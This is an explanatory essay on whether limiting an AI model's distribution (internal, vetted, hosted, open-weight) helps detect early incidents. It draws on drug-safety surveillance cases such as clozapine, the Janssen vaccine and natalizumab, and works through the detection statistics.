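# Does restricting the distribution of AI models help detect early incidents?

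## Drug distribution, AI release and how each is monitored

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it for its own staff, offer it to customers it has checked, sell access to anyone through an app, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. Most of the debate over these options concerns how much good and harm each would do. A narrower question is how soon anyone would notice the harm. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether because a user misused it or because the model misbehaved without being prompted to. Limiting who can use a model might make early incidents easier or harder to detect.

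The answer isn't obvious, because restriction pushes in both directions. A developer with a few hundred known customers can watch them closely, so a larger share of whatever goes wrong reaches someone able to investigate it. That share is the *capture rate*. But a few hundred customers also give a harm fewer chances to occur. The number of people or uses through which it could occur is the *exposure*, and it matters just as much:

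expected harms seen = exposure × risk per user × capture rate

Suppose, hypothetically, that a product harms one user in 10,000. With a million users and a capture rate of 5%, it causes about 100 harms, of which five are detected. A restricted version with 5,000 users and perfect capture causes half a harm on average, so the most likely outcome is that there is no harm to detect. Harming far fewer people may well be the best reason to restrict the product, but it is separate from whether restriction helps detection. Perfect capture detects only 20 times as many harms per user as a 5% rate. If the risk per user stays the same, cutting the number of users by more than a factor of 20 therefore reduces the expected number of harms detected.

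After a harm is noticed, someone still has to stop it. A *recall* is any action that stops or corrects a product already in use. How a developer releases a model affects the chances of a recall, separately from its effect on exposure and capture. Drug regulators have dealt with exposure, capture and recall for decades, both for products that anyone can buy and for products that only enrolled patients can get.

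### How a drug reaction becomes a signal

Clinical trials can't find all of a drug's risks, as the US Food and Drug Administration explains in a best-practice guide for the staff who monitor drugs already on sale (FDA, 2024). Far more patients take a drug after approval than before it, and more of them have other illnesses or take other medicines. Data on pregnant and elderly patients are usually limited when a drug is approved. A reaction that is rare or needs an unusual combination of circumstances may never occur during a trial.

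Suppose a patient falls ill after starting a new drug. FDA would call the illness an adverse event, which means any untoward medical occurrence associated with a drug's use, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. Overdoses, the effects of abuse and the drug's failure to work all count. The patient may tell a doctor, or may tell nobody. The doctor, patient or a relative can report the event to the manufacturer or directly to FDA, but for most drugs none of them has to. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the manufacturer to pass certain reports on to FDA, within 15 calendar days if the reaction is both serious and unexpected.

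This is *spontaneous reporting*, surveillance that depends on people choosing to report a suspected harm. It covers everyone who takes the drug, but information is lost at every step. The FDA says that underreporting is common and that the quality of reports varies widely. A useful report gives the course of the illness, when it began relative to the first dose, and how it ended. A report's *completeness* is the share of needed facts it contains, and reviewers sometimes have to ask the reporter for missing ones.

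The reports go into a database that FDA long ran as the Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. FDA is now merging FAERS with its systems for vaccines, devices, food and other products. The agency announced the launch of the combined system on March 11, 2026, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026).

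For a drug with a new active ingredient, FDA's reviewers generally screen incoming reports every week for the first three years. After that, the weekly check covers only events they have already marked for attention. They also run statistical searches for drugs and events that are reported together more often than expected from the rest of the database. They are looking for a *signal*, which is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. Many signals could turn out to be false alarms.

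To judge a single report, reviewers consider the timing, whether similar drugs cause the same reaction, whether the biology makes sense, how good the information is, and what else could explain the illness. Timing is most informative when the patient stops the drug, recovers, and then takes it again. FDA holds that one well-documented case in which the reaction returns can strongly suggest, or even establish, that the drug caused it. Estimating a rate of harm from reports is harder. Reviewers can divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions, but an unknown share of harms is never reported, and the number of prescriptions is itself an estimate.

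*Active surveillance* avoids some of these problems by looking for harms in a defined group of users instead of waiting for reports. FDA's Sentinel system does this with insurance claims, electronic health records and other data that stay with the partner organisations holding them. Registries are a more deliberate form of active surveillance, in which investigators enrol users and follow them over time. Pregnancy registries, for example, enrol patients before anyone knows how the pregnancy will end, so researchers know how many people were exposed and don't have to rely on memory after a bad outcome. But these registries tend to be small, so they can miss a modest rise in a birth defect that is already fairly common, and the patients who enrol may differ from those who don't. Even when nobody has restricted a drug, then, a monitoring method can record harms well but cover few of the drug's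 users.

In 2007 Congress told FDA to prepare a summary of each drug's adverse reactions 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later. Many products for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, so their summaries never came due. Congress later dropped the requirement, after FDA had concluded that the summaries mostly duplicated its ordinary surveillance.

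### Restricted distribution

*Restricted distribution* means supplying a drug only through enrolled prescribers, pharmacies or patients, often with required monitoring. The United States imposes these restrictions through risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS). Many REMS, however, involve little more than leaflets and letters. According to *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024), a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, 67 of the 312 REMS were active.

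The strict REMS contain "elements to assure safe use". FDA's *What's in a REMS?* lists six, four of which control access to the drug. FDA can require certified prescribers, certified pharmacies, a particular setting such as a hospital, or proof of some safe condition, such as a negative pregnancy test, before the patient gets the drug. The other two track patients who receive it, through required monitoring, such as regular eye tests for a drug that can damage vision, and enrolment in a registry.

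FDA can impose these elements only to reduce a specific serious risk that is already on the drug's label, and only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw the drug. They aren't meant to discover new harms, and tests chosen for one risk can miss others, as eye tests would miss liver damage. A strict programme might still help detect unexpected harms, since it brings patients back to a clinician and leaves a list of who took the drug, and some registries record any side effects patients have. How often such programmes reveal unexpected harms is an empirical question about particular drugs.

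FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* also reminds doctors outside the enrolled group that they may treat the consequences of these drugs even if they never prescribe them, for example in an emergency department. Regulators can combine restriction with active surveillance, which is a separate tool. In a study completed in 2024, the Sentinel Initiative's *Drugs with Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* project used insurance-type data to count how often pharmacies and clinics supplied drugs under the strict programmes, as a baseline for later safety studies.

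### Four forms of AI release

AI developers also choose how widely to distribute a model. *Internal use* means that only the developer's staff and systems use the model, including in tests. *Vetted access* means that the developer approves each user or organisation before they can use a model on its servers. A *hosted model* runs on servers that its developer or another provider controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights (the numbers set during training) are public.

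For detecting incidents, what matters is who ends up holding the records, who knows the users and who can pull the plug.

| Form of release | Who holds the logs | Who knows the users | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer, since they are its own staff and systems | The developer |
| Vetted access | The developer or its hosting partner | The developer, which approved them | The developer or host, for one user or for all |
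| Hosted model | The host; an app maker also has records from its own app | The host knows its account holders; an app maker may know the people behind an account | The host, for one account or for everyone |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs each copy, if they keep logs at all | Nobody knows all of them; a download site may know its account holders | Only whoever runs a copy; a download site can stop new downloads |

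The biggest step in releasing a model is from hosting it to publishing its weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an API provider can monitor use, limit its rate, check who users are and block them at any time. People who download weights can keep them, and if they run the model on their own machines, nobody else may be able to monitor its use. Vetted access has a less obvious drawback. *Beyond Release* notes that a developer may struggle to pick the right people, and that choosing them by field of expertise can exclude someone who would have contributed something unforeseen. This suggests that a hand-picked group might share blind spots when looking for incidents.

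Real arrangements are more complicated than the four rows of the table. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) separate three jobs: developing a model, hosting it and building the application that people use. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. But the language-learning company Duolingo built its Duolingo Max app on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft hosted the French company Mistral's largest model on its own cloud. When different companies do these jobs, the app maker receives the usage data and the host also processes it, though customers often expect the host not to look at it. The developer may see very little of this data, despite knowing the most about how the model works.

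The use of open-weight models can sometimes be monitored, because large models are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at home would take at least eight high-end processors, costing about $200,000 before servers. Many people who want a model of that size will rent access from a hosting company, which can keep logs just as OpenAI can. Some small models, however, run on a personal computer, with no host to keep logs. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) conclude that anyone tracking the effects of open models should look to the sites that offer downloads and the companies that host the models, since the developers may be badly placed to do it. Download counts and query volumes measure exposure, so an investigator would still need another way to learn about the harms.

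### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Several parts of drug monitoring have counterparts in AI. Patients exposed to a drug correspond to a model's users, or to its individual uses, and a brand and batch number correspond to a model version. A patient's report is like a user's complaint. Scanning a host's logs is active surveillance, and vetted access is AI's closest equivalent to a strict REMS. Internal use somewhat resembles a clinical trial, with few users under close observation, but a trial's protocol requires staff to record what happens to every participant, while a developer's employees may use the model for their work without recording the results. An open-weight model somewhat resembles an off-patent drug that many companies make.

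Drug distribution has no good counterpart to the hosted AI model. A drug company knows roughly how many pills it sold, but it doesn't observe patients taking them. Widely distributed drugs usually have thin records, and restricting distribution is one way regulators get better ones. A company that hosts a popular model can have millions of users and a record of every exchange. The trade-off between wide use and good records, which is hard to escape in medicine, may therefore be much weaker for AI, as long as the model stays on someone's servers and someone examines the logs.

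Other differences make AI incidents harder to detect than drug reactions. Patients who have a bad reaction mostly want help, so they have a reason to report it. Someone using a model to write malware wants to stay hidden, and the victim may not know that AI was involved. Drug abuse is a closer comparison for this kind of incident. FDA warns that harms from abuse may occur outside the health care system and go unreported, that often only the person abusing the drug can identify the product, and that the people harmed may often never have had a prescription. FDA's reviewers therefore turn to calls to poison control centres, surveys of people entering treatment, and death records. AI investigators would need equivalent sources, because logs record only use and the harm often happens elsewhere. Stein and colleagues argue for linking usage data to incident data for roughly this reason.

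Models are also far easier to copy and change than drugs. Making a pill takes a factory, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can undo a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. This can also happen to hosted models if the host lets customers fine-tune them. A report that names a popular open-weight model could therefore refer to the original or to any modified version. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem. Patients who take a generic often report the brand name, and FDA's reviewers then have great difficulty working out whose product was involved.

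AI investigators have one large advantage over drug investigators, which is that they can replay an incident. Giving a patient a suspect drug a second time is dangerous, and the original reaction can't be observed again. An investigator with the log of an AI incident can give the same input to the same model hundreds of times and count how often the bad behaviour returns. This requires both the log and the exact version of the model, and it works less well if the model was acting on outside systems that have since changed. A host can change a model without notice, so outsiders may be unable to repeat what they saw earlier. With open weights, anyone can keep the exact version, but the log exists only if the person running that copy saved it, and someone who meant to cause harm has little reason to share it.

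## How many uses it takes for a rare harm to show

Multiplying exposure, risk and capture rate gives the average number of reports. A developer also needs to know the chance of getting enough reports to notice a pattern.

With N users, a risk of p per user and a capture rate of r, that average is

λ = N × p × r

If harms are rare and strike users independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events turn up in a large group. The chance of at least k reports is then

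P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

An average of half a report, for example, gives a 39% chance of at least one report and only a 1.4% chance of three.

*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) does this accounting for drugs, and allows the same drug to have different capture rates for different harms. In its invented example, patients take a painkiller a million times, and 5,000 of the episodes of illness that follow include bleeding in the gut. The database receives 400 reports of such bleeding, a capture rate of 8%, but it receives reports of only 2% of all episodes of illness that follow the drug.

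### Vetted access and public release compared

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer either gives 10,000 vetted users access to a model and captures 90% of the harms, or releases it to 1,000,000 members of the public and captures 5%. In both cases, three reports of the same harm count as a signal.

| Risk per user | Release | Expected harms | Expected reports | Chance of a signal |
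|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Vetted | 20 | 18 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | Public | 2,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | Vetted | 2 | 1.8 | 27% |
| 1 in 5,000 | Public | 200 | 10 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Vetted | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Public | 50 | 2.5 | 46% |

When the harm affects 1 user in 500, both releases are almost certain to reveal it, but vetted access does so after far fewer people are harmed. On average, the third report arrives after about 3 people (3 ÷ 0.9) have suffered the harm under vetted access, and after 60 (3 ÷ 0.05) under public release.

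For a harm that affects 1 user in 20,000, the public release has nearly an even chance of producing a signal, but about 50 people suffer the harm in the process. The vetted release has only a 1.1% chance. Even if monitoring caught every case, that would rise only to 1.4%, because the harm is unlikely to happen three times among so few users.

The comparison depends on N × r, roughly the number of users the developer is effectively watching. That is 9,000 under vetted access and 50,000 under public release, so public release can reveal harms between five and six times as rare. It has a better-than-even chance of revealing any harm more common than about 1 in 19,000, compared with about 1 in 3,400 for vetted access. A developer that hosts its model and checks the logs well might raise the public capture rate far above 5%, which would widen the gap.

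When each use of a model carries a risk of harm, N should count uses instead of people. Ten thousand engineers who run a model all day may use it more than a million people who occasionally ask it a question. In that case, limiting the number of customers would reduce exposure much less than it reduces the head count.

### What it means to see no cases

Suppose that nobody reports a harm at all. If the developer would have seen every case, the chance that N users produce none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

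p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* explains to doctors that an event not seen among 100 people could still have a risk of up to 3%, and one not seen among 1,000 could have a risk of up to 0.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small early trials.

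When only a fraction r of harms is reported, N × r replaces N. If the 10,000 vetted users generate no reports, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 3,000, which would mean about three unseen harms. If the million public users generate none, the risk is probably below 1 in 17,000. That limit is tighter, but 60 people could still have suffered the harm without anyone telling the developer. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, caution against dismissing a safety concern just because no cases appeared in a study.

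### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

Wide use of Johnson & Johnson's Janssen COVID-19 vaccine quickly exposed a very rare harm. FDA authorised the vaccine on February 27, 2021. On April 13, in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021), FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use because six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts. By then Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses.

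*Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) later reported 54 cases in about 14.1 million doses, using a definition that also covered clots elsewhere in the body. That is 3.83 cases per million doses, or about 1 in 260,000. At that rate, a trial would have to vaccinate about 780,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. The company's large pre-authorisation trial did include one case, in a man, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021), but a single case is hard to interpret.

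US authorities were running two monitoring systems at once. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports about anyone who has had a vaccine. A newer system, v-safe, sent regular health surveys by text message to people who signed up. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) analysed survey answers from 338,765 Janssen recipients. At 3.83 cases per million, a group of that size would contain 1.3 cases on average, and the chance of seeing three or more would be about 14%, even if every case were reported. The analysed surveys also stopped a week after vaccination, while the median patient's symptoms began on day eight.

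V-safe was far better than VAERS at detecting common reactions. In the first week, 76% of v-safe participants reported fatigue, headache or another reaction affecting the whole body. VAERS received 13,725 reports of all kinds, fewer than two per thousand doses, so it must have missed nearly all the mild reactions. It was much better at detecting the clots, which put patients in hospital and which health care providers were legally required to report.

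The Janssen clots were also relatively easy to detect. European doctors had just described similar clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, so American reviewers knew what to look for, and clots combined with low platelets are unusual enough that six cases stood out.

Wide use did much less to expose narcolepsy after Pandemrix, a vaccine used in the 2009 influenza pandemic. An epidemiological study in Finland found 46 cases among 688,566 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, about 17 times the rate of the Janssen clots. Yet Caster and colleagues found that by mid-August 2010, ten months after vaccinations began, the Finnish authorities had received one report of narcolepsy in that age group, a capture rate of about 2%. Narcolepsy usually comes on gradually and can take a long time to diagnose, so a doctor has little reason to connect it with an injection months earlier.

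### When early users are different

In the worked example, vetted and public users face the same risk. This is probably wrong for misuse, since vetting is largely meant to keep misusers out. Suppose that 1 member of the public in 2,000 tries to misuse the model and that one attempt in ten causes harm, which gives the same overall risk of 1 in 20,000. If vetting excludes 95% of would-be misusers, the 10,000 vetted users will include an average of 0.25 misusers, and the chance of at least one report is about 2%. The developer could then learn almost nothing about what the public would do from a clean record among vetted users, and the rule of three would not apply to the public.

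The difference can also favour vetted access. Security researchers or biologists may give a model harder tasks than most people do, and so run into failures sooner. If their risk were ten times the public's, the chance of a signal for the 1-in-20,000 harm would rise from 1% to 83%. The two releases would be equally good at detection here if vetted users faced between five and six times the public's risk. A gap that large seems plausible for some technical failures but very unlikely for deliberate misuse.

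Drug researchers have the same problem with volunteers. Hammad and colleagues point out that people who join a study or registry may be more health-conscious than other patients, or sicker. Close observation also distorts the data, because doctors record more illnesses in patients they examine more often. In the worked example, vetted access produces 18 times as many reports per user as public release even though the risk is identical, so comparing raw report rates would make the vetted model look much more dangerous.

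The first few cases of a harm may be unrepresentative even when the users are fairly typical. The first 15 confirmed Janssen cases after authorisation, reviewed by MacNeil and colleagues, were all in women, 13 of them under 50. In the later count by Oliver and colleagues, 17 of the 54 patients were men, and about half were women under 50. Some younger women may have chosen other vaccines after the warning, but chance could also have exaggerated the pattern in the first 15 cases.

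### Late harms and coincidences

The example also assumed that harms appear at once. When they take time, more people use the product before anyone knows there is a problem. Six Janssen cases were known on the day of the pause, but 39 of the 54 patients in the final count had been vaccinated before that day. The broader definition explains part of the gap. Delay probably explains most of the rest, since symptoms took between 6 and 15 days to appear in the early cases and reports took longer.

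The first rotavirus vaccine followed a similar course. The trials had found a few cases of intussusception, a blockage of the bowel. The excess wasn't statistically significant, but officials arranged to look for more cases in VAERS. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, 15 reports led to a suspension less than a year after the vaccine's introduction. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* recounts that the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999, by which time there were 101 confirmed cases.

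AI can also cause harms that surface slowly, such as a security flaw in model-written code that nobody finds for months. If a million people start using a model in the first month, and a harm to 1 user in 500 takes two months to surface, 2,000 users will already be affected before the first report. Under vetted access there would be 20. Slow harms therefore strengthen the case for a small initial release, provided the developer waits long enough before expanding it.

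Some reported harms will be coincidences. By April 21, 2021, VAERS had received 88 reports of deaths after the Janssen vaccine. In preliminary reviews, only three, all in patients with brain clots, appeared to be linked to the vaccine. Some users of a popular chatbot will also have a mental health crisis for unrelated reasons, and automated misuse detectors will raise false alarms.

Wide release makes this problem worse. Suppose an event happens to 1 user in 10,000 regardless of the model. The vetted group will generate 0.9 coincidental reports on average and has a 6% chance of reaching three. The public release will generate five on average and has an 88% chance of reaching three. Raising the threshold to ten reports would cut the public release's false-alarm rate to 3%. But if the model also caused the same event in 1 user in 20,000, the public release would reach ten reports only about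 22% of the time, compared with a 46% chance of reaching the original threshold of three if there were no coincidental reports. Having a million users is therefore much less of an advantage when the harm looks like something that often happens anyway.

Investigators can calculate how surprising a cluster of cases is if they know the background rate and the number of users. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends doing this first with the definite cases, then with all cases, and then with up to ten times as many, to allow for under-reporting. This correction is rough because the share of cases that get reported changes over time. Publicity and lawsuits can sharply increase reporting, which is why Caster and colleagues ignored Pandemrix reports that arrived after the publicity began.

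The Poisson formula can also fail because AI harms are often not independent. A bad update can affect every user on the same day, and one determined attacker can cause dozens of incidents. Reports then come in bursts, with longer quiet periods between them than the formula predicts.

### Comparing shares of reports

Often nobody knows how many people use a product. Investigators can still check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of its reports, which is called disproportionality. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* defines as the share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

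| | Reports of seizures | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 3 | 197 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The ratio is (3 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 20,000) = 1.5% ÷ 0.5% = 3. Under-reporting cancels out if it affects every kind of harm equally, but people usually report a larger share of serious or well-publicised harms than of others.

With so few reports, the ratio is very unstable. One more seizure report would raise it to about 4, and one fewer would lower it to about 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 9.4, so the data are compatible with no excess. If the new drug had 30 seizure reports out of 2,000, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.5. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns that small counts produce large estimates with wide intervals, which leads to many false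 signals for very rare events.

Some of these estimates are very large. *Post-marketing safety of immunomodulatory drugs in multiple myeloma* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2022) found 14 reports linking thalidomide with medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The reporting odds ratio, a closely related measure, was 564, with an interval from 306 to 1,041. The ratio alone can't show whether the drug caused the tumours or the patients already had them.

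Larger counts also require judgement. *Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis* calculated ratios for clots of all kinds reported to VAERS by the end of 2021, comparing each vaccine with every other vaccine in the database. Janssen's ratio was 6.84, based on 992 cases. Pfizer's was 2.45, which also passed the study's thresholds. But the comparison group included vaccines given mainly to children, who rarely have clots, so Pfizer's ratio may partly reflect its recipients' ages.

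A harm's share of a product's reports can also give an upper limit on its risk. Caster and colleagues prove that this holds if there is no more than one episode of illness per use on average and people report this harm at least as readily as others. In Finland, narcolepsy accounted for 1 of 177 Pandemrix reports from the age group, so the upper limit was 0.56%. Dividing the one report by the number of people vaccinated gives a lower limit of 1.5 per million. The study's figure of about 67 per million lies between them, but the upper limit is almost 4,000 times the lower limit. An investigator who doesn't know how many people use an open-weight model could calculate only the upper limit.

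FDA uses disproportionality to generate hypotheses, and tells its reviewers that a normal ratio doesn't rule out a signal. When a model is released only to a small vetted group, there may be too few reports to calculate a useful ratio, so investigators have to study each case closely. That can be enough when the harm is distinctive, as in FDA's example of a rare brain disease in psoriasis patients who took the drug efalizumab.

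## What restricted and closely monitored drugs revealed

Strict drug programmes usually combine limits on supply with required follow-up. If a programme catches a harm early, either part could be the reason. It matters which one, because regulators can require follow-up without limiting supply. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, and natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, are useful cases because each is linked to a second harm that its programme wasn't designed to find. The link is well established for clozapine but only suspected for natalizumab.

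### "No blood, no drug"

Clozapine helps many people with schizophrenia for whom other drugs have failed. It can also cause agranulocytosis, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can make an infection fatal. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1975, six months after clozapine reached Finland, 17 patients developed agranulocytosis and eight of them died. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* dates the episode to 1979 and gives 18 cases among 2,000 patients. On either account, a harm that affects nearly 1 user in 100 was discovered quickly in a small population, and no registry was needed to discover it.

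Several countries withdrew clozapine. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that the manufacturer run a registry. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) describes the registry's rules. Doctors and pharmacists had to register, as did every patient before the first dose. The company checked each new patient against its database and refused anyone who had already lost too many white cells on clozapine. Patients needed a white cell count above 3,500 per cubic millimetre to start treatment. They then had weekly blood tests, and the pharmacist dispensed a seven-day supply only with a current result. Treatment could continue only while the count stayed above 3,000, and a count below 2,000 ended it permanently. Company staff later checked the records for missing tests and for prescriptions that had continued despite low counts.

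From February 1990 to December 1994, 99,502 patients took clozapine under these rules. Of these, 382 developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of its complications. Honigfeld and colleagues had expected 995 cases, based on the low end of an earlier estimate of 1% to 2%, and up to 149 deaths.

This before-and-after comparison is weak. Four of the five authors came from Novartis, which made the drug and paid for the work. The expected rate of 1% was based partly on European studies from the 1970s and 1980s and partly on 1,743 American trial patients, of whom 1% is only 17 people. Patients who started in late 1994 hadn't yet reached the third month, when the risk peaks, so the observed rate of 0.38% somewhat understates the risk of a full course. The estimate of expected deaths is even less reliable. Honigfeld and colleagues borrowed a fatality rate from mianserin, an antidepressant, and put it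 at about 20%, but 149 deaths in 995 cases is 15%. Doctors may also have treated infections better in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

Even so, the fall in deaths holds under some fairly harsh assumptions. If the registry prevented no agranulocytosis at all, and clozapine simply causes 382 cases in that many people, a fatality rate of 15% would have meant 57 deaths instead of 12. Earlier detection is also a plausible explanation for the fall. In the early European experience, as many as half of patients died if infection set in before the diagnosis, and none died if a blood test came first and the doctor promptly stopped the drug. The milder drop in white cells that usually precedes agranulocytosis was about as common under the registry (2.95% of patients) as in the earlier trials (2.8%), which is what one would expect if the drug was doing the same damage and doctors were catching it sooner.

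Most of the benefit seems to have come from the tests. An earlier analysis of the same registry, *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths* (1996), found that the company had refused patients 28 times because of an earlier blood problem, and later cleared 15 of them. Refusals therefore kept clozapine from 13 people, far too few to account for some 600 missing cases. But the tests got done because the company controlled the supply. Honigfeld and colleagues estimated that the rate of white cell monitoring was 30% to 45% in the 1970s. Under the registry, which withheld pills from patients who missed a test, compliance was 97%.

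The registry was also a complete list of the people taking clozapine, so researchers could use it to look for effects that a white cell count can't reveal. One study examined causes of death among 67,072 patients. Compared with people not taking clozapine, these patients had a much lower suicide rate and slightly more deaths from respiratory disease, clots in the lungs and faults in the heart's electrical conduction.

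### The heart problem that the blood tests missed

Clozapine can also cause inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis), usually in the first weeks of treatment. The registry was poorly suited to detecting it because its weekly blood test was used to check for low white cell counts. *Clozapine-Induced Myocarditis* (Munshi, Volochniouk and colleagues, 2014) lists a raised white cell count among the most common abnormal results in these patients. A patient with myocarditis could therefore pass the test and receive another week's supply of the drug.

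Individual doctors recognised the myocarditis instead. Munshi and colleagues trace the first case report to 1980, a decade before the American registry opened. Most later reports came from Australia, including a review of 116 suspected cases between 1993 and 2003. The papers Munshi and colleagues cite include one in *The Lancet* in 1999 and one on American patients in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001. Honigfeld and colleagues don't discuss myocarditis in their review of the registry's first five years.

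Munshi and colleagues collected estimates of how often clozapine patients develop myocarditis, which range from 0.015% to 1.2%. Among the registry's 99,502 patients, those rates would mean between 15 and about 1,200 cases. The upper figure is three times the number of agranulocytosis cases. The true number is unknown. The registry could have missed these cases because early myocarditis feels like flu or shows up as a fast pulse, which clozapine often causes anyway.

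More recent estimates are even further apart. Bridges, Secchi and colleagues (2026), in *Myocarditis monitoring during clozapine initiation*, cite a range from 0.03% to 8%, with the highest rates in Australia. Part of that gap is probably real, since raising the dose quickly seems to increase the risk. Part comes from different definitions, and doctors also find more cases when they look systematically. Guidelines in Australia, New Zealand and Germany call for weekly blood tests for signs of heart damage during the first four to six weeks of treatment.

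British patients have no such guarantee. Bridges and colleagues audited people starting clozapine at one English mental health trust between January 2021 and March 2024. The patients came from a national clozapine registry, so they already had to have weekly blood counts. Of the 180 with complete records, eight (4%) had both of the tests used to monitor for myocarditis, troponin and C-reactive protein, in each of the first four weeks. A laboratory could have run both tests alongside the compulsory count. More than 40 years after the first case report, a strict programme was collecting blood every week but routinely checking it for only one of the two dangers. The audit didn't establish whether anyone's myocarditis went undiagnosed because of this.

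An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. If it restricts a model because it fears one kind of misuse and then searches its vetted users' logs only for that misuse, it may learn very little about anything else the model does.

### Why FDA ended the clozapine programme

In February 2025, the FDA told prescribers and pharmacies that it no longer expected them to take part in the clozapine programme, and it formally removed the programme on June 13. Its safety announcement still describes severe neutropenia, a dangerously low count of the same white cells, as potentially fatal and still recommends the blood tests (FDA, 2025).

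FDA no longer thought doctors needed a registry to make them test. Its review drew on 20 years of data, including health records from the Department of Veterans Affairs and studies through Sentinel, the active surveillance system. FDA concluded that prescribers understood the risk better than in 1989 and that the drug's label, with a new guide for patients, was now enough. Outside advisers who met in November 2024 generally agreed that testing should continue but no longer needed to be documented through the programme. Patients and caregivers at the meeting said the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment.

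The harm mostly occurs early in treatment, which also counts against testing everyone so often for life. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, a national study, found that agranulocytosis was about 70 times rarer by the third year of treatment than in the first. The researchers saw two cases in 11,361 person-years beyond the second year.

The removal created a natural experiment, which so far has results only for prescribing. Preusch and colleagues followed prescribing in the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. New clozapine prescriptions rose gradually, from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 person-months before the change to 15.0 after it. The average number of new patients each month fell from 154 to 140 because the records covered far fewer people in the later period, so the higher rate may partly reflect who was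 left in the data. The study didn't measure neutropenia. If some doctors have stopped testing, the harm will be harder to see than it would have been in 2024, because doctors no longer send test results to a central database. FDA would have to learn of it from spontaneous reports or studies of health records.

### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they do the damage in multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in 2004 on an accelerated schedule. Within months, three people who had taken it developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an infection in which a normally dormant virus destroys brain tissue. Two had multiple sclerosis, one had Crohn's disease, and two of the three died (Kawamoto, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2012, *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*). The manufacturer withdrew the drug in February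 2005. It returned in June 2006, after a review of every patient who had received it in trials, but only through a restricted programme called TOUCH.

All three cases came from clinical trials, two of them from a single trial with 1,171 participants. This is good evidence that small, closely followed groups can reveal some kinds of harm. PML is distinctive enough for three cases to be alarming, and it turned out to be fairly common among users. *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis* (Sabol, Noxon and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 4.2 cases per 1,000 patients, or about 1 in 240. The Janssen vaccine's clots were roughly a thousand times rarer.

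TOUCH limits natalizumab to enrolled doctors and patients and to authorised pharmacies and infusion centres. It also collects clinical information on every American patient three months after the first dose and every six months after that, with much more detail if the patient develops PML. Surveillance after the drug's return identified three things that raise the risk of PML: antibodies to the virus, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and more than two years on natalizumab. Doctors can now use these to tell low-risk patients from high-risk ones. It is unclear how much TOUCH contributed to these findings, because doctors in more than 50 countries use the drug and most of them work outside the American programme.

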